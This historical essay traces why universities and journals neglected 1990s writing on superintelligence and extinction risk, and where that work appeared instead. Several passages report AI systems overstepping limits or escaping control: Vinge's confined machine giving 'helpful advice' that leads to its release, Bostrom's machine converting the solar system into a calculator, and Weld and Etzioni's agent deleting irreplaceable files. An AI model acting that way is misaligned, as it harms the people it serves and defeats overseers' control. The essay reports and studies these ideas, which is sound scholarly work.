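# Academic neglect of superintelligence in the late 1990s and the outlets that published the work instead

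## Superintelligence, extinction risk and the routes to publication in the 1990s

In the late 1990s a small group of writers argued that machines might soon far exceed human intelligence, and that humanity might not survive the new technologies of the coming century. Philosophy and AI journals published little of this work. Most of it appeared on mailing lists, on personal web pages and in small new journals. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found that the discussion was still taking place mostly outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. The central argument was older than the web, however, and had first appeared in a respectable academic series.

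### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher. In a draft that he put on the web in December 1997, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The breadth matters. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion that May, and it came nowhere near qualifying. The definition covers any physical form, from a digital computer to cultured brain tissue. The later text, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also allows for a superintelligence with no conscious experience, and rules out companies and the scientific community, on the ground that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person. (Nobody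 can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

Why expect such a thing to arrive quickly? The classic argument is that of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. With one step that Chalmers makes explicit, the third, the reasoning runs:

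1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
3. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The second machine would be a better designer again, and could improve on itself in the same way.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition when they quote him.

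Good's short argument relies on several assumptions that he did not defend. One is that intelligence is a single quantity by which people and machines can be ranked. The argument also concerns what machines could do, and a machine able to design its successor might never do so. Chalmers handles this by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise, where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban. His three premises are that there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

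Good's argument also does not specify how much more intelligent each machine is than the one before. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, intelligence would grow without limit. If the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, so endless improvement would produce no explosion. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast, and much of the serious disagreement about the intelligence explosion is about that premise.

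Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a separate argument about speed, made in 1985, and quotes a compressed version from a 1996 web essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that hardware designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-level machines then take over the design work. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would end the doubling at some point, but Chalmers replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so speed could still increase a great deal first.

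Writers often call all of this "the singularity", but the word is ambiguous because some of them mean only that technological change in general is speeding up. Chalmers takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning.

Good published his idea with a scholarly publisher, Academic Press, in a chapter on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of its series *Advances in Computers*. According to his note, which the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, the chapter grew out of talks at a University of California conference in October 1962 and an engineers' meeting in January 1963. It mainly presents a theory of how the brain represents meaning, and Good gives the intelligence explosion barely a sentence in his summary. He also remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

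### Extinction risk

Six years before the 1965 chapter, Good (1959) wrote in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out early. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without anything terrible happening, if people gradually evolved into a different species.

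The wider term "existential risk" came into use slightly later. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any threat that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such outcomes include extinction and a world in which people survive but can never develop further. In his example of extinction by superintelligence, someone gives a machine a mathematical problem, and the machine kills that person, without malice, by converting all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

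### Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper

Few academics took up Good's chapter. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the idea to a wider public. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. His best-remembered paper on it appeared ten years later.

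Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly after. Because enthusiasts had been making similar predictions about AI for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman by linking themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of hardware, which bears on the first three routes.

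Vinge, who does not cite the 1959 report, thought that Good had captured the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence. A machine of that kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge thought that confining it would fail, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought competition would defeat a ban too, because any advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

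He listed physical human extinction as one possible outcome, and doubted that it was the most frightening one. He also described how his forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people then supposed, the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

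Vinge presented the paper on 30 and 31 March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA printed it in the proceedings. A slightly different version ran that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a popular magazine that had grown out of the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog*. According to the guest editor's introduction to *Technological Singularity*, Vinge's fiction had haunted the editor for years, and the editor invited Vinge to contribute, so he revised the symposium paper. Neither version appeared in a journal that philosophers or AI researchers would have checked. The text would also have looked odd to them, because nine of its thirty references are to science fiction and one is an appeal for help in finding a source that Vinge half remembered.

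### The writers and how they knew one another

In 1998, Bostrom was a doctoral student in the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics. Robin Hanson was a scholar in health policy research at Berkeley's School of Public Health, according to his web page *How to Reach Robin Hanson*. He had trained in physics and the philosophy of science before turning to social science. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctoral dissertation at the California Institute of Technology on four puzzles, including product bans and persistent disagreement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the established figure of the three. Harvard University Press had published his book *Mind Children* in 1988.

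Anders Sandberg had just begun a computer science doctorate on neural network models of memory at Stockholm University, as the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* records. Max More, who had emigrated from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor, led the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky was a teenager with no degree or post. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

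Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, brought these people together when no university department would have. It also gave them a personal stake in the subject. Bostrom explained in *FAQ*, a mailing-list post of August 1998, that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, either by gradually augmenting their brains or by "uploading" (transferring a mind to a computer).

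More and a co-editor, Tom Morrow, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the institute in 1992. Its followers called themselves extropians, and many people first met transhumanist ideas on its mailing list. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, remembers Hanson and Sandberg as among the more thoughtful regulars in those circles. Sandberg kept web pages that listed transhumanist material online, and a later profile, *Anders Sandberg*, describes them as a hub for newcomers in the 1990s. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement academically respectable.

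### How a paper became academic knowledge

In 1998, academic work generally gained respectability through publication in a journal. By convention, an author sent a manuscript to only one journal at a time. The editor could reject it without review or post it to a few specialists, usually two or three, for peer review. These reviewers worked unpaid and anonymously, and recommended acceptance, revision or rejection. A verdict could easily take six months, and an accepted paper might wait another year to appear in print. In computer science, conferences with their own reviewers filled much of the same role more quickly.

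Peer review requires specialists in a paper's subject. An editor knows whom to ask about a paper on Kant, but it is much less clear who should have reviewed one that estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the price of chips and drew conclusions about the future of humanity.

Journal publication also helped readers find a paper. University libraries subscribed to the journal, and indexing services entered its articles in the databases that scholars searched, *The Philosopher's Index* for philosophers and the *Science Citation Index* for scientists. The services chose which journals to cover, and a student who searched the literature in the normal way would probably never come across a paper in a journal they left out. Scholars cited the papers they found, and the citation indexes counted those citations, so a paper's influence became a number attached to its author. A modern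 example is the Australian National University's entry for Chalmers's *The singularity*, which labels it a peer-reviewed article and gives it 427 citations.

Those labels affected salaries, because hiring committees and grant panels read lists of publications. In Britain, the government's 1996 Research Assessment Exercise graded university departments on up to four publications from each researcher, and the grades determined how much research money a department received. Bostrom and Sandberg still had academic careers to make, and Hanson was a year away from his first professorship, in economics. Working on superintelligence left all three less time for papers that a committee would count. Moravec and Yudkowsky faced less pressure, because Moravec already had a post and Yudkowsky was not looking for one.

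Scholars in some fields circulated work before a journal accepted it. Economists had working papers, computer scientists had technical reports, and since 1991 physicists had been posting preprints to an electronic archive at Los Alamos, now called arXiv. Philosophers had no outlet of comparable standing. Even in physics, readers trusted a preprint largely because they knew the author's laboratory and expected the paper to appear in a journal within a year or so.

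### What the web changed

Publishing on a personal web page removed the delay and nearly all of the cost. Anyone with an account at a university or a commercial provider could post a paper in an afternoon, and readers anywhere could get it the same day without a library. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* carried a notice that let anyone copy the whole essay, and copies spread, including one on a Carnegie Mellon server. Even a reviewed journal could publish quickly if it didn't have to wait for a printer. On 23 March 1998, Bostrom told a mailing list in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that a paper by Moravec was out in the first issue of the World Transhumanist Association's online *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal had received the paper the previous December.

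Authors could also keep revising a paper after putting it on the web. Bostrom labelled his 1997 draft "Version 1.1", revised it in October 1998, and added postscripts until 2008. Revisions are useful when a paper discusses the speed of the latest supercomputer, but they make the paper harder to cite, because two people who read the page in different years may have read different arguments.

Web publication did not give a paper academic standing. No editor had rejected or accepted it, so readers who didn't know the author had to judge the argument unaided or rely on clues such as an affiliation. Yudkowsky had no department to name. Bostrom signed his August 1998 post on superintelligence with the full name of his department, though the department had no part in it.

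## How far universities and journals neglected the subject, and the explanations offered

By 2010 Chalmers was among the best-known living philosophers of mind, and the intelligence explosion had interested him since he was a student. He wrote that the idea had not attracted philosophers, cognitive scientists or AI researchers, though one might expect it to. He called this resistance a shame and suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" was perhaps the reason for it.

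In a footnote, Chalmers named six works by four academics as exceptions. They were Moravec's books of 1988 and 1998, Bostrom's papers of 1998 and 2003, a 2008 piece by Hanson and a 2005 piece by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Chalmers offered these as examples and did not claim to have searched thoroughly. He left out Solomonoff's 1985 article, although he had described it a page earlier. Only three of the six works date from before 2000, and Moravec wrote two of those.

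In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue about Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) broadly agreed but attributed the neglect mainly to philosophers. Awret wrote that mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists had discussed the singularity, but that until recently it had been less popular in philosophy.

### Counting papers

Bostrom had made a similar complaint in 2002 about the wider subject of existential risk, writing that scholars had produced more work on the "life-habits of the dung fly" than on existential risk. He gave no figures, and the comparison is less fair than it sounds. Biologists had studied dung flies for decades, but Bostrom was introducing the term "existential risk" in that paper, so there was no earlier literature under that name. Later in the paper he mentions a "vast literature" on the strategy and politics of nuclear war, to which he had nothing to add.

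Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* included a chart based on an August 2012 search of Scopus, a commercial database of academic papers. It compares results for "dung beetle" (his earlier comparison used the dung fly), "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The bars have no printed totals, but the scale runs to 1,000 papers and human extinction trails the other three. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mocked the beetle comparison as "amusingly wrong-headed", since somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. That is true, but Bostrom was complaining about how little research human extinction received relative to other topics.

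A better objection is that a danger, unlike an insect, goes by many names. A paper on the climatic effects of nuclear war or the odds of an asteroid strike may never use the phrase "human extinction", and a search for that phrase will then miss it. Bostrom concedes this in a note, where he says that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such were rare but that a great deal of academic work bore on particular risks. Of the four general treatments he lists, only the philosopher John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) dates from the 1990s.

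The web post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the exercise on Google Scholar, counting items since 2018. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and including asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts brought it to 1,180. When the search excluded entries that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them, the beetle count fell to 1,080 and the risk count was higher. In a sample read for the post, all the beetle papers were about beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with human extinction. A phrase count can therefore be too high or too low, and a modest change in the search can reverse the ranking.

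The most careful recent count is by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. The yearly number rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some results were irrelevant, such as papers that call an illness an "existential risk", and the team removed groups of irrelevant papers before analysing the rest. They also warn that the literature relevant to such risks is "much larger" than what uses these terms.

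The growth since 2010 is real, but none of these counts measures the neglect of superintelligence in the late 1990s. The Scopus and Google Scholar searches covered extinction in general and came much later, and the terms Jehn and colleagues searched for only became established in the 2000s. The best evidence for the 1990s is the short list of exceptions.

### The work that did appear

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) appeared in a special issue on AI of *Human Systems Management*, a management journal. Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which AI researchers usually treat as the start of their field. By 1985 he was working outside the universities, at Oxbridge Research, which had a post-office box in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as its address.

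His article sets out a series of milestones, from a general theory of problem solving, through a machine about as capable as a person in several fields, to one many times as capable as all the world's computer scientists. The last step rests on a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then:

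- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows with the rate of spending on machines, *R*, and with what the money buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper.

Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size. He took that rate to be normal at the time. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, that date is about eleven years away. With ten times the spending, it is less than five years away.

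He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not take this one literally. The doubtful assumption, he wrote, was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the eleven years very likely. He worried that people would have to absorb a century of inventions in about a year, but did not mention human extinction.

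Moravec had more success with books. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, and about ten years later Oxford University Press published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. In both he expected machines to match and then surpass people within decades, and he welcomed them as humanity's descendants. University presses send manuscripts to outside readers, so specialists had presumably judged his case twice. But these were books for a wide public, and a publisher can reasonably accept such a book because it is interesting, without thinking that it establishes its conclusions.

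AI researchers did publish on machines that harm people, as long as they could imagine building those machines soon. Clarke (1993) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article on information technology in *Computer*, the magazine of a large professional society. A year later, Weld and Etzioni (1994) discussed the same rules in *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper at AAAI-94, one of the field's main conferences.

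One of their examples is a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. They wanted such an agent to obey "dont-disturb" constraints. Each constraint specifies a condition, such as "every file that is not on tape still exists", and the agent may not make that condition false where it was true at the start. The agent need not repair damage that was already there. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each effect with each constraint. If they conflict, it can arrange circumstances in which the harmful effect will not occur, satisfy the constraint another way, for instance by backing up the file before deleting it, or look for a different action. These constraints outrank the user's orders, which in turn outrank a weaker kind of constraint, "restore", that requires the agent to tidy up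 after itself.

Weld and Etzioni assumed an agent with complete and correct information, in a world that only the agent changes. Their paper does not discuss a superintelligence that outwits its owners. They called it "a call to arms", took its title from science fiction, and had grants from the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation. So neither a link with science fiction nor a claim that machines might be dangerous was enough by itself to disqualify a paper. Reviewers could check this paper's definitions, its algorithm and its estimate of the algorithm's running time.

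*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the standard university textbook. Its closing chapter has a short section headed "What if we do succeed?" Many students must have seen it, but a few paragraphs at the end of a very long book did not make the question a research topic.

Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, organised a symposium on superintelligent machines there in 1999 and another, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", at Stanford on 1 April 2000. An announcement forwarded by Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, lists the Stanford speakers as including Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and the astronomer Frank Drake. Kurzweil and Moravec had both just published books on the subject. The Foresight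 Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the Stanford event the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years". This praise implies that universities had held few such debates, though the institute, which promoted nanotechnology, was hardly neutral, since one of the speakers, Ralph Merkle, was affiliated with it.

None of these works is an article about superintelligence in a philosophy journal or a leading AI journal. The subject appeared in books, a management journal and the last pages of a textbook, and at a public event. The only works on the list that appeared where philosophers and AI researchers looked for each other's research are about near-term software agents.

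### Speculation and failed promises

Nobody seems to have asked editors at the time why they published so little on the subject. The explanations are therefore conjectures, and most come from people who wanted it to get more attention.

Journals printed plenty of speculation, so Chalmers's suggestion that the topic was too speculative cannot be right as it stands. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist, and in the same year Robert Freitas designed a self-reproducing interstellar probe in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. By the end of the 1990s philosophers were debating in *Mind* whether probability theory shows that humanity will die out soon. These papers used methods that specialists in an existing field could check, such as an engineering calculation or a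 theorem about probability. Writing on superintelligence drew on several fields, and none of them had a method for assessing the whole. Bostrom says much the same about existential risks, the biggest of which he says do not suit "plug-and-play" research methods. Speculation probably did put reviewers off, but mainly where they could not tell good speculation from bad.

AI's record of failed promises seems at first to be a strong explanation for the neglect. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. By the early 1990s the market for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, had collapsed, and funding for AI had become scarce. A researcher who promised superhuman machines then would have reminded colleagues of these embarrassing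 failures. Vinge knew of the problem and credited the writer Charles Platt with pointing it out.

The failed promises may well have made AI researchers more cautious in the 1990s, but they do not explain why researchers ignored Good's chapter in the late 1960s, when optimism was at its height and the promises had not yet failed. Nor does the explanation cover philosophers, who had no grants that depended on AI's reputation. Raj Reddy, a prominent sceptic who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked, gave a different reason. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Reddy said none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities.

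### Philosophers and the question of whether machines can think

Philosophers had argued about AI for decades, mostly over whether a machine could think at all. Hubert Dreyfus held that human intelligence is not a matter of following explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would never match it. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, held that the mind does things no computation can do. John Searle argued that a program might produce all the right answers and still understand nothing.

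If Searle is right, a machine could still outthink everyone in the practical sense, design its successors and kill people without understanding any of it. Chalmers therefore sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. If Dreyfus or Penrose is right, ordinary rule-based or computational machines cannot reach superintelligence, and a philosopher convinced by either would have had a good reason to think the subject pointless. Chalmers replies that neither objection rules out artificial systems in general. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a neural network, and Penrose that it might exploit special quantum processes. People might learn to build machines that work in the same way.

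Hardly anyone made that connection in the 1990s, and the writers on superintelligence were partly responsible. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom mentions Penrose's quantum proposal, calls it implausible, and assumes it is false. Hofstadter did something similar at a Stanford symposium. Three days after the event, Linksvayer (2000) pointed out in a mailing-list post, *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, that the panel included nobody who thinks intelligence requires a biological brain. Leaving the objection out saved time, but it also left the philosophers who had written most about AI out of the discussion.

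The habit lasted at least until 2012. Awret records that when the philosopher Daniel Dennett commented on Chalmers's singularity paper that year, he set the singularity aside and discussed Chalmers's theory of consciousness. This explanation fits the philosophers better than the others proposed, because their debate about machine minds had its own classic papers and thought experiments but did not cover the consequences of very capable machines. It fits the AI researchers much less well, since most of them paid little attention to Searle.

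### Money and the lack of a home discipline

For AI researchers, the evidence points more towards money as the explanation. In 1985, during the boom in expert systems, Solomonoff complained that too few people were working on general theories of intelligence, and that the systems' commercial success had "lured many bright graduate students away" to industrial applications. In 1998 Bostrom remarked that leading AI laboratories might get brain-scale hardware sooner if funding agencies came to appreciate the potential of superintelligence, which suggests he thought they did not yet.

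The fullest testimony, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), covers a later period. It is the final report of the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded in 2005. Sandberg says that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that the institute had none of these at the beginning. It started because a private donor, James Martin, funded it. In the early years it had a director and three salaried researchers, who felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers and at times worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members had talked about extinction through AI for years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

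Sandberg was one of those researchers, and fundraisers tend to remember funders as timid. But the details are specific, and they reflect badly on the institute as well as the funders. If people with Oxford posts and a sympathetic donor put superintelligence aside in 2006 for work that was easier to fund, a doctoral student in 1998 had even more reason to do so. Weld and Etzioni's grants fit the same pattern, because their work on agents was part of planning, an established branch of AI.

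Work on superintelligence could be published without a discipline devoted to it, as Solomonoff's article shows, but nobody had a professional duty to read it. A paper on planning gets readers because other people work on planning and must keep up. Solomonoff's equations appeared among papers on management, and no group of specialists had to accept, correct or refute them.

### Whether the arguments were too weak

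Perhaps academics ignored the subject because the arguments were poor. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported, and that even the later, more careful versions by Chalmers and Bostrom fail. The 1990s versions were easier to criticize. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021 by extrapolating computing speed, but he later marked the page "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the estimate. Chalmers defends the general idea but thinks hardware trends are a poor guide, because the main obstacle is finding the right software. A reviewer in 1998 could fairly have rejected many of the papers then circulating on the web.

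That would justify rejecting particular papers, but it does not explain the silence. Philosophers usually respond to a bad argument if its conclusion interests them. Searle's thought experiment, for example, drew criticism for decades, mostly from people who thought it was wrong. If philosophers had read the argument for an intelligence explosion and found it weak, one would expect published refutations from the 1990s, but neither Chalmers nor Awret points to a body of such work in their surveys of the field.

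Sceptical replies came quickly once they were invited. Awret and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at the closing party of a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. They wanted philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and science fiction writers to respond to Chalmers's paper, and according to Awret the commentaries filled two issues. Several were hostile. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that the methods which first produce human-level AI could simply be extended. The response in 2012 is an imperfect guide to what an editor could have drawn in 1998, because a famous philosopher's target article attracts more attention than an unknown student's web page. But it does suggest that specialists had objections to make, and that they had not kept quiet because the case was weak.

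Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis has found "no shortage of advocates". That fairly describes the period since 2010, but only two of the five advocates he names, Good and Solomonoff, published their defences before then.

### Rejected, or never submitted

"Neglect" could mean that editors rejected papers, that authors never submitted them, or that journals published them and nobody responded. Unfair rejections would be the editors' fault, but editors could not have judged papers that were never submitted.

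The accounts of neglect contain no documented rejection. Chalmers writes of academic resistance but cites no paper that a journal refused. Bostrom's list of barriers to research on existential risk includes scope-insensitive moral feelings and the difficulty of international cooperation, but not hostile referees. Sandberg describes the tastes of funders and pressure on what to write, but no specific rejection. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that no rejections happened, because journals keep them confidential and authors seldom publicize them. Without a documented case, though, the claim that journals turned this work away is a guess.

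There is better evidence that authors held back. Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium and then, by invitation, for a popular magazine. Chalmers was interested in the intelligence explosion and, from the mid-1990s, had the reputation to publish on it almost anywhere, but by his own account an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, an event outside the universities, spurred him to think further about it. An author who expected a long wait, a puzzled reviewer, little credit from a hiring committee and the stigma of transhumanism could sensibly decide not to submit. Expecting rejection keeps work out of the literature much as rejection does, but it leaves no rejection letters as evidence, and some authors may have been wrong about what editors would have done.

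The clearest cases of neglect are works that were published but whose arguments other academics did not take further. Good, already an eminent figure, published his chapter with a scholarly press, and Solomonoff published his article in a journal. In 1998 a university had few people who would develop such arguments, while a mailing list of enthusiasts could produce a dozen replies by the next morning.

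## The Extropians mailing list and Extropy magazine

The best-known of these mailing lists, Extropians, grew out of a magazine. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist politics, Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024) trace both to More and his co-editor Tom Morrow, whose real name was Tom W. Bell, who were students at the University of Southern California at the time. More had gone to Los Angeles to write a philosophy doctorate on personal identity. According to The Observer (1995), while at Oxford he had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension (freezing after death in the hope of later revival). Morrow came up with the magazine's name. He told the list that he had coined "extropy" in January 1988, while reading about entropy, because he wanted a word for movement towards greater information.

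The first issue of *Extropy* appeared in August or September 1988 in 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Sixteen more had appeared by 1996. In March 1997, More (1997, *Extropy Institute information*) announced that issue 18 would come out on the web in July. In November, More (1997, *Extropy Institute*) announced that the move to the web would happen at the end of that month and said that the online version was for "intelligent non-specialists". He did not present the magazine as a scholarly journal, and the topics he advertised that year included nanotechnology, machine intelligence, nutritional supplements, investment opportunities and how to abolish income tax.

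### What Extropy printed on machine intelligence

Reboil's wiki page on *Extropy* lists the magazine's contents from the second issue onwards. That issue carried More's review of Moravec's *Mind Children*. Simon Levy then wrote a seven-part introduction to "neurocomputing", which covered perceptrons (simple artificial neural networks), artificial life and genetic algorithms. Moravec contributed two articles. Several writers discussed uploading, including Ralph Merkle in issue 11 and Hanson in issue 13. Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" considered what would happen to society if engineers learned to copy human minds before they could build artificial ones.

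No title on the list mentions superintelligence or the danger that machines might pose if they overtook people. Two mention the singularity, but one of those articles is about wormholes. Titles are a crude guide to content, since an article on uploads may well discuss minds that run a thousand times faster than a brain. Still, the magazine seems to have printed much more on life extension, free markets and electronic money than on machines overtaking people.

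An author could write for *Extropy* and still publish in journals. In issue 8 Hanson proposed "idea futures", a scheme for betting on disputed questions, under the subtitle "Encouraging an Honest Consensus". His web page *The Economics of Science Fiction* lists a 1995 article with the same subtitle in the academic journal *Social Epistemology*, along with his reply to comments on it. The idea thus drew more published response than Solomonoff's equations had. However, it concerned how to settle scientific disputes, a subject that philosophers and sociologists of science already studied.

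### The list and its lost years

The Extropians email list began in 1991. Bell and Taillandier write that digital communication connected young academics, lone enthusiasts and transhumanist organisations across the United States and Europe, and they call the list a popular platform for transhumanists across the West. Wilson (1994), a subscriber, forwarded the list's own count of only 24 messages for 23 May to 3 June of that year. The surviving archive, from later years, shows much heavier traffic. The web post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts it at about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day.

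The same post reproduces a list of notable members from Wikipedia that includes Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. The list makes the membership look more distinguished than it was, because it names eleven people out of 2,000, chosen for what they did afterwards. Minsky, at least, had a real connection to the group, since he gave the keynote address at the Extropy Institute's 1995 conference. He was willing to speak to extropians at a time when the leading AI journals printed almost nothing on superintelligence, their favourite subject.

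Hardly anything remains of the list's first five years. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the old list had been private and that members needed a poster's permission to forward a message, so anything of value on it was "essentially lost". He listed two advantages of this privacy. Members could say what they thought with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it, and some believed they could send copyrighted material because posting to a private list was not "publishing", a belief Freeman found dubious. More confirmed the next day that nobody had an archive of those years and said that the current web archive was a couple of weeks old. Whatever members wrote to one another on the list about Vinge's paper when it came out in 1993 is therefore lost, unless somebody kept private copies.

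From the summer of 1996 anyone with a web browser could read the messages, although in 1997 More still described the list as members-only and counted a subscription among the benefits of joining the institute. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the extropians*, reports being constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk already appears in the 1996 messages, but Tabarrok knew what to look for. Bell and Taillandier also used the archive and found mainly political thought: proposals for private law, floating settlements outside any state's jurisdiction, and colonies in space. Both descriptions can be true, because the archive contains 130,000 messages.

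### One week in 1998

In September 1998 Hanson tried to hold an orderly debate on the mailing list about Vinge's idea of the singularity, and Vinge sent replies. On 11 September Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. As a result, he said, discussion broke up into a list of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism to make progress. Five days later he conceded that his attempt to focus everyone on Vinge's version had failed.

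Hanson then stated a single view precisely enough for people to criticize it. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, sent to the list on 30 September, Hanson (1998) said he had "finally" done some formal analysis and invited members to download the paper. Using a standard model of economic growth, he concluded that machines able to replace human workers could make the economy grow ten or more times faster while wages fell as fast as computer prices.

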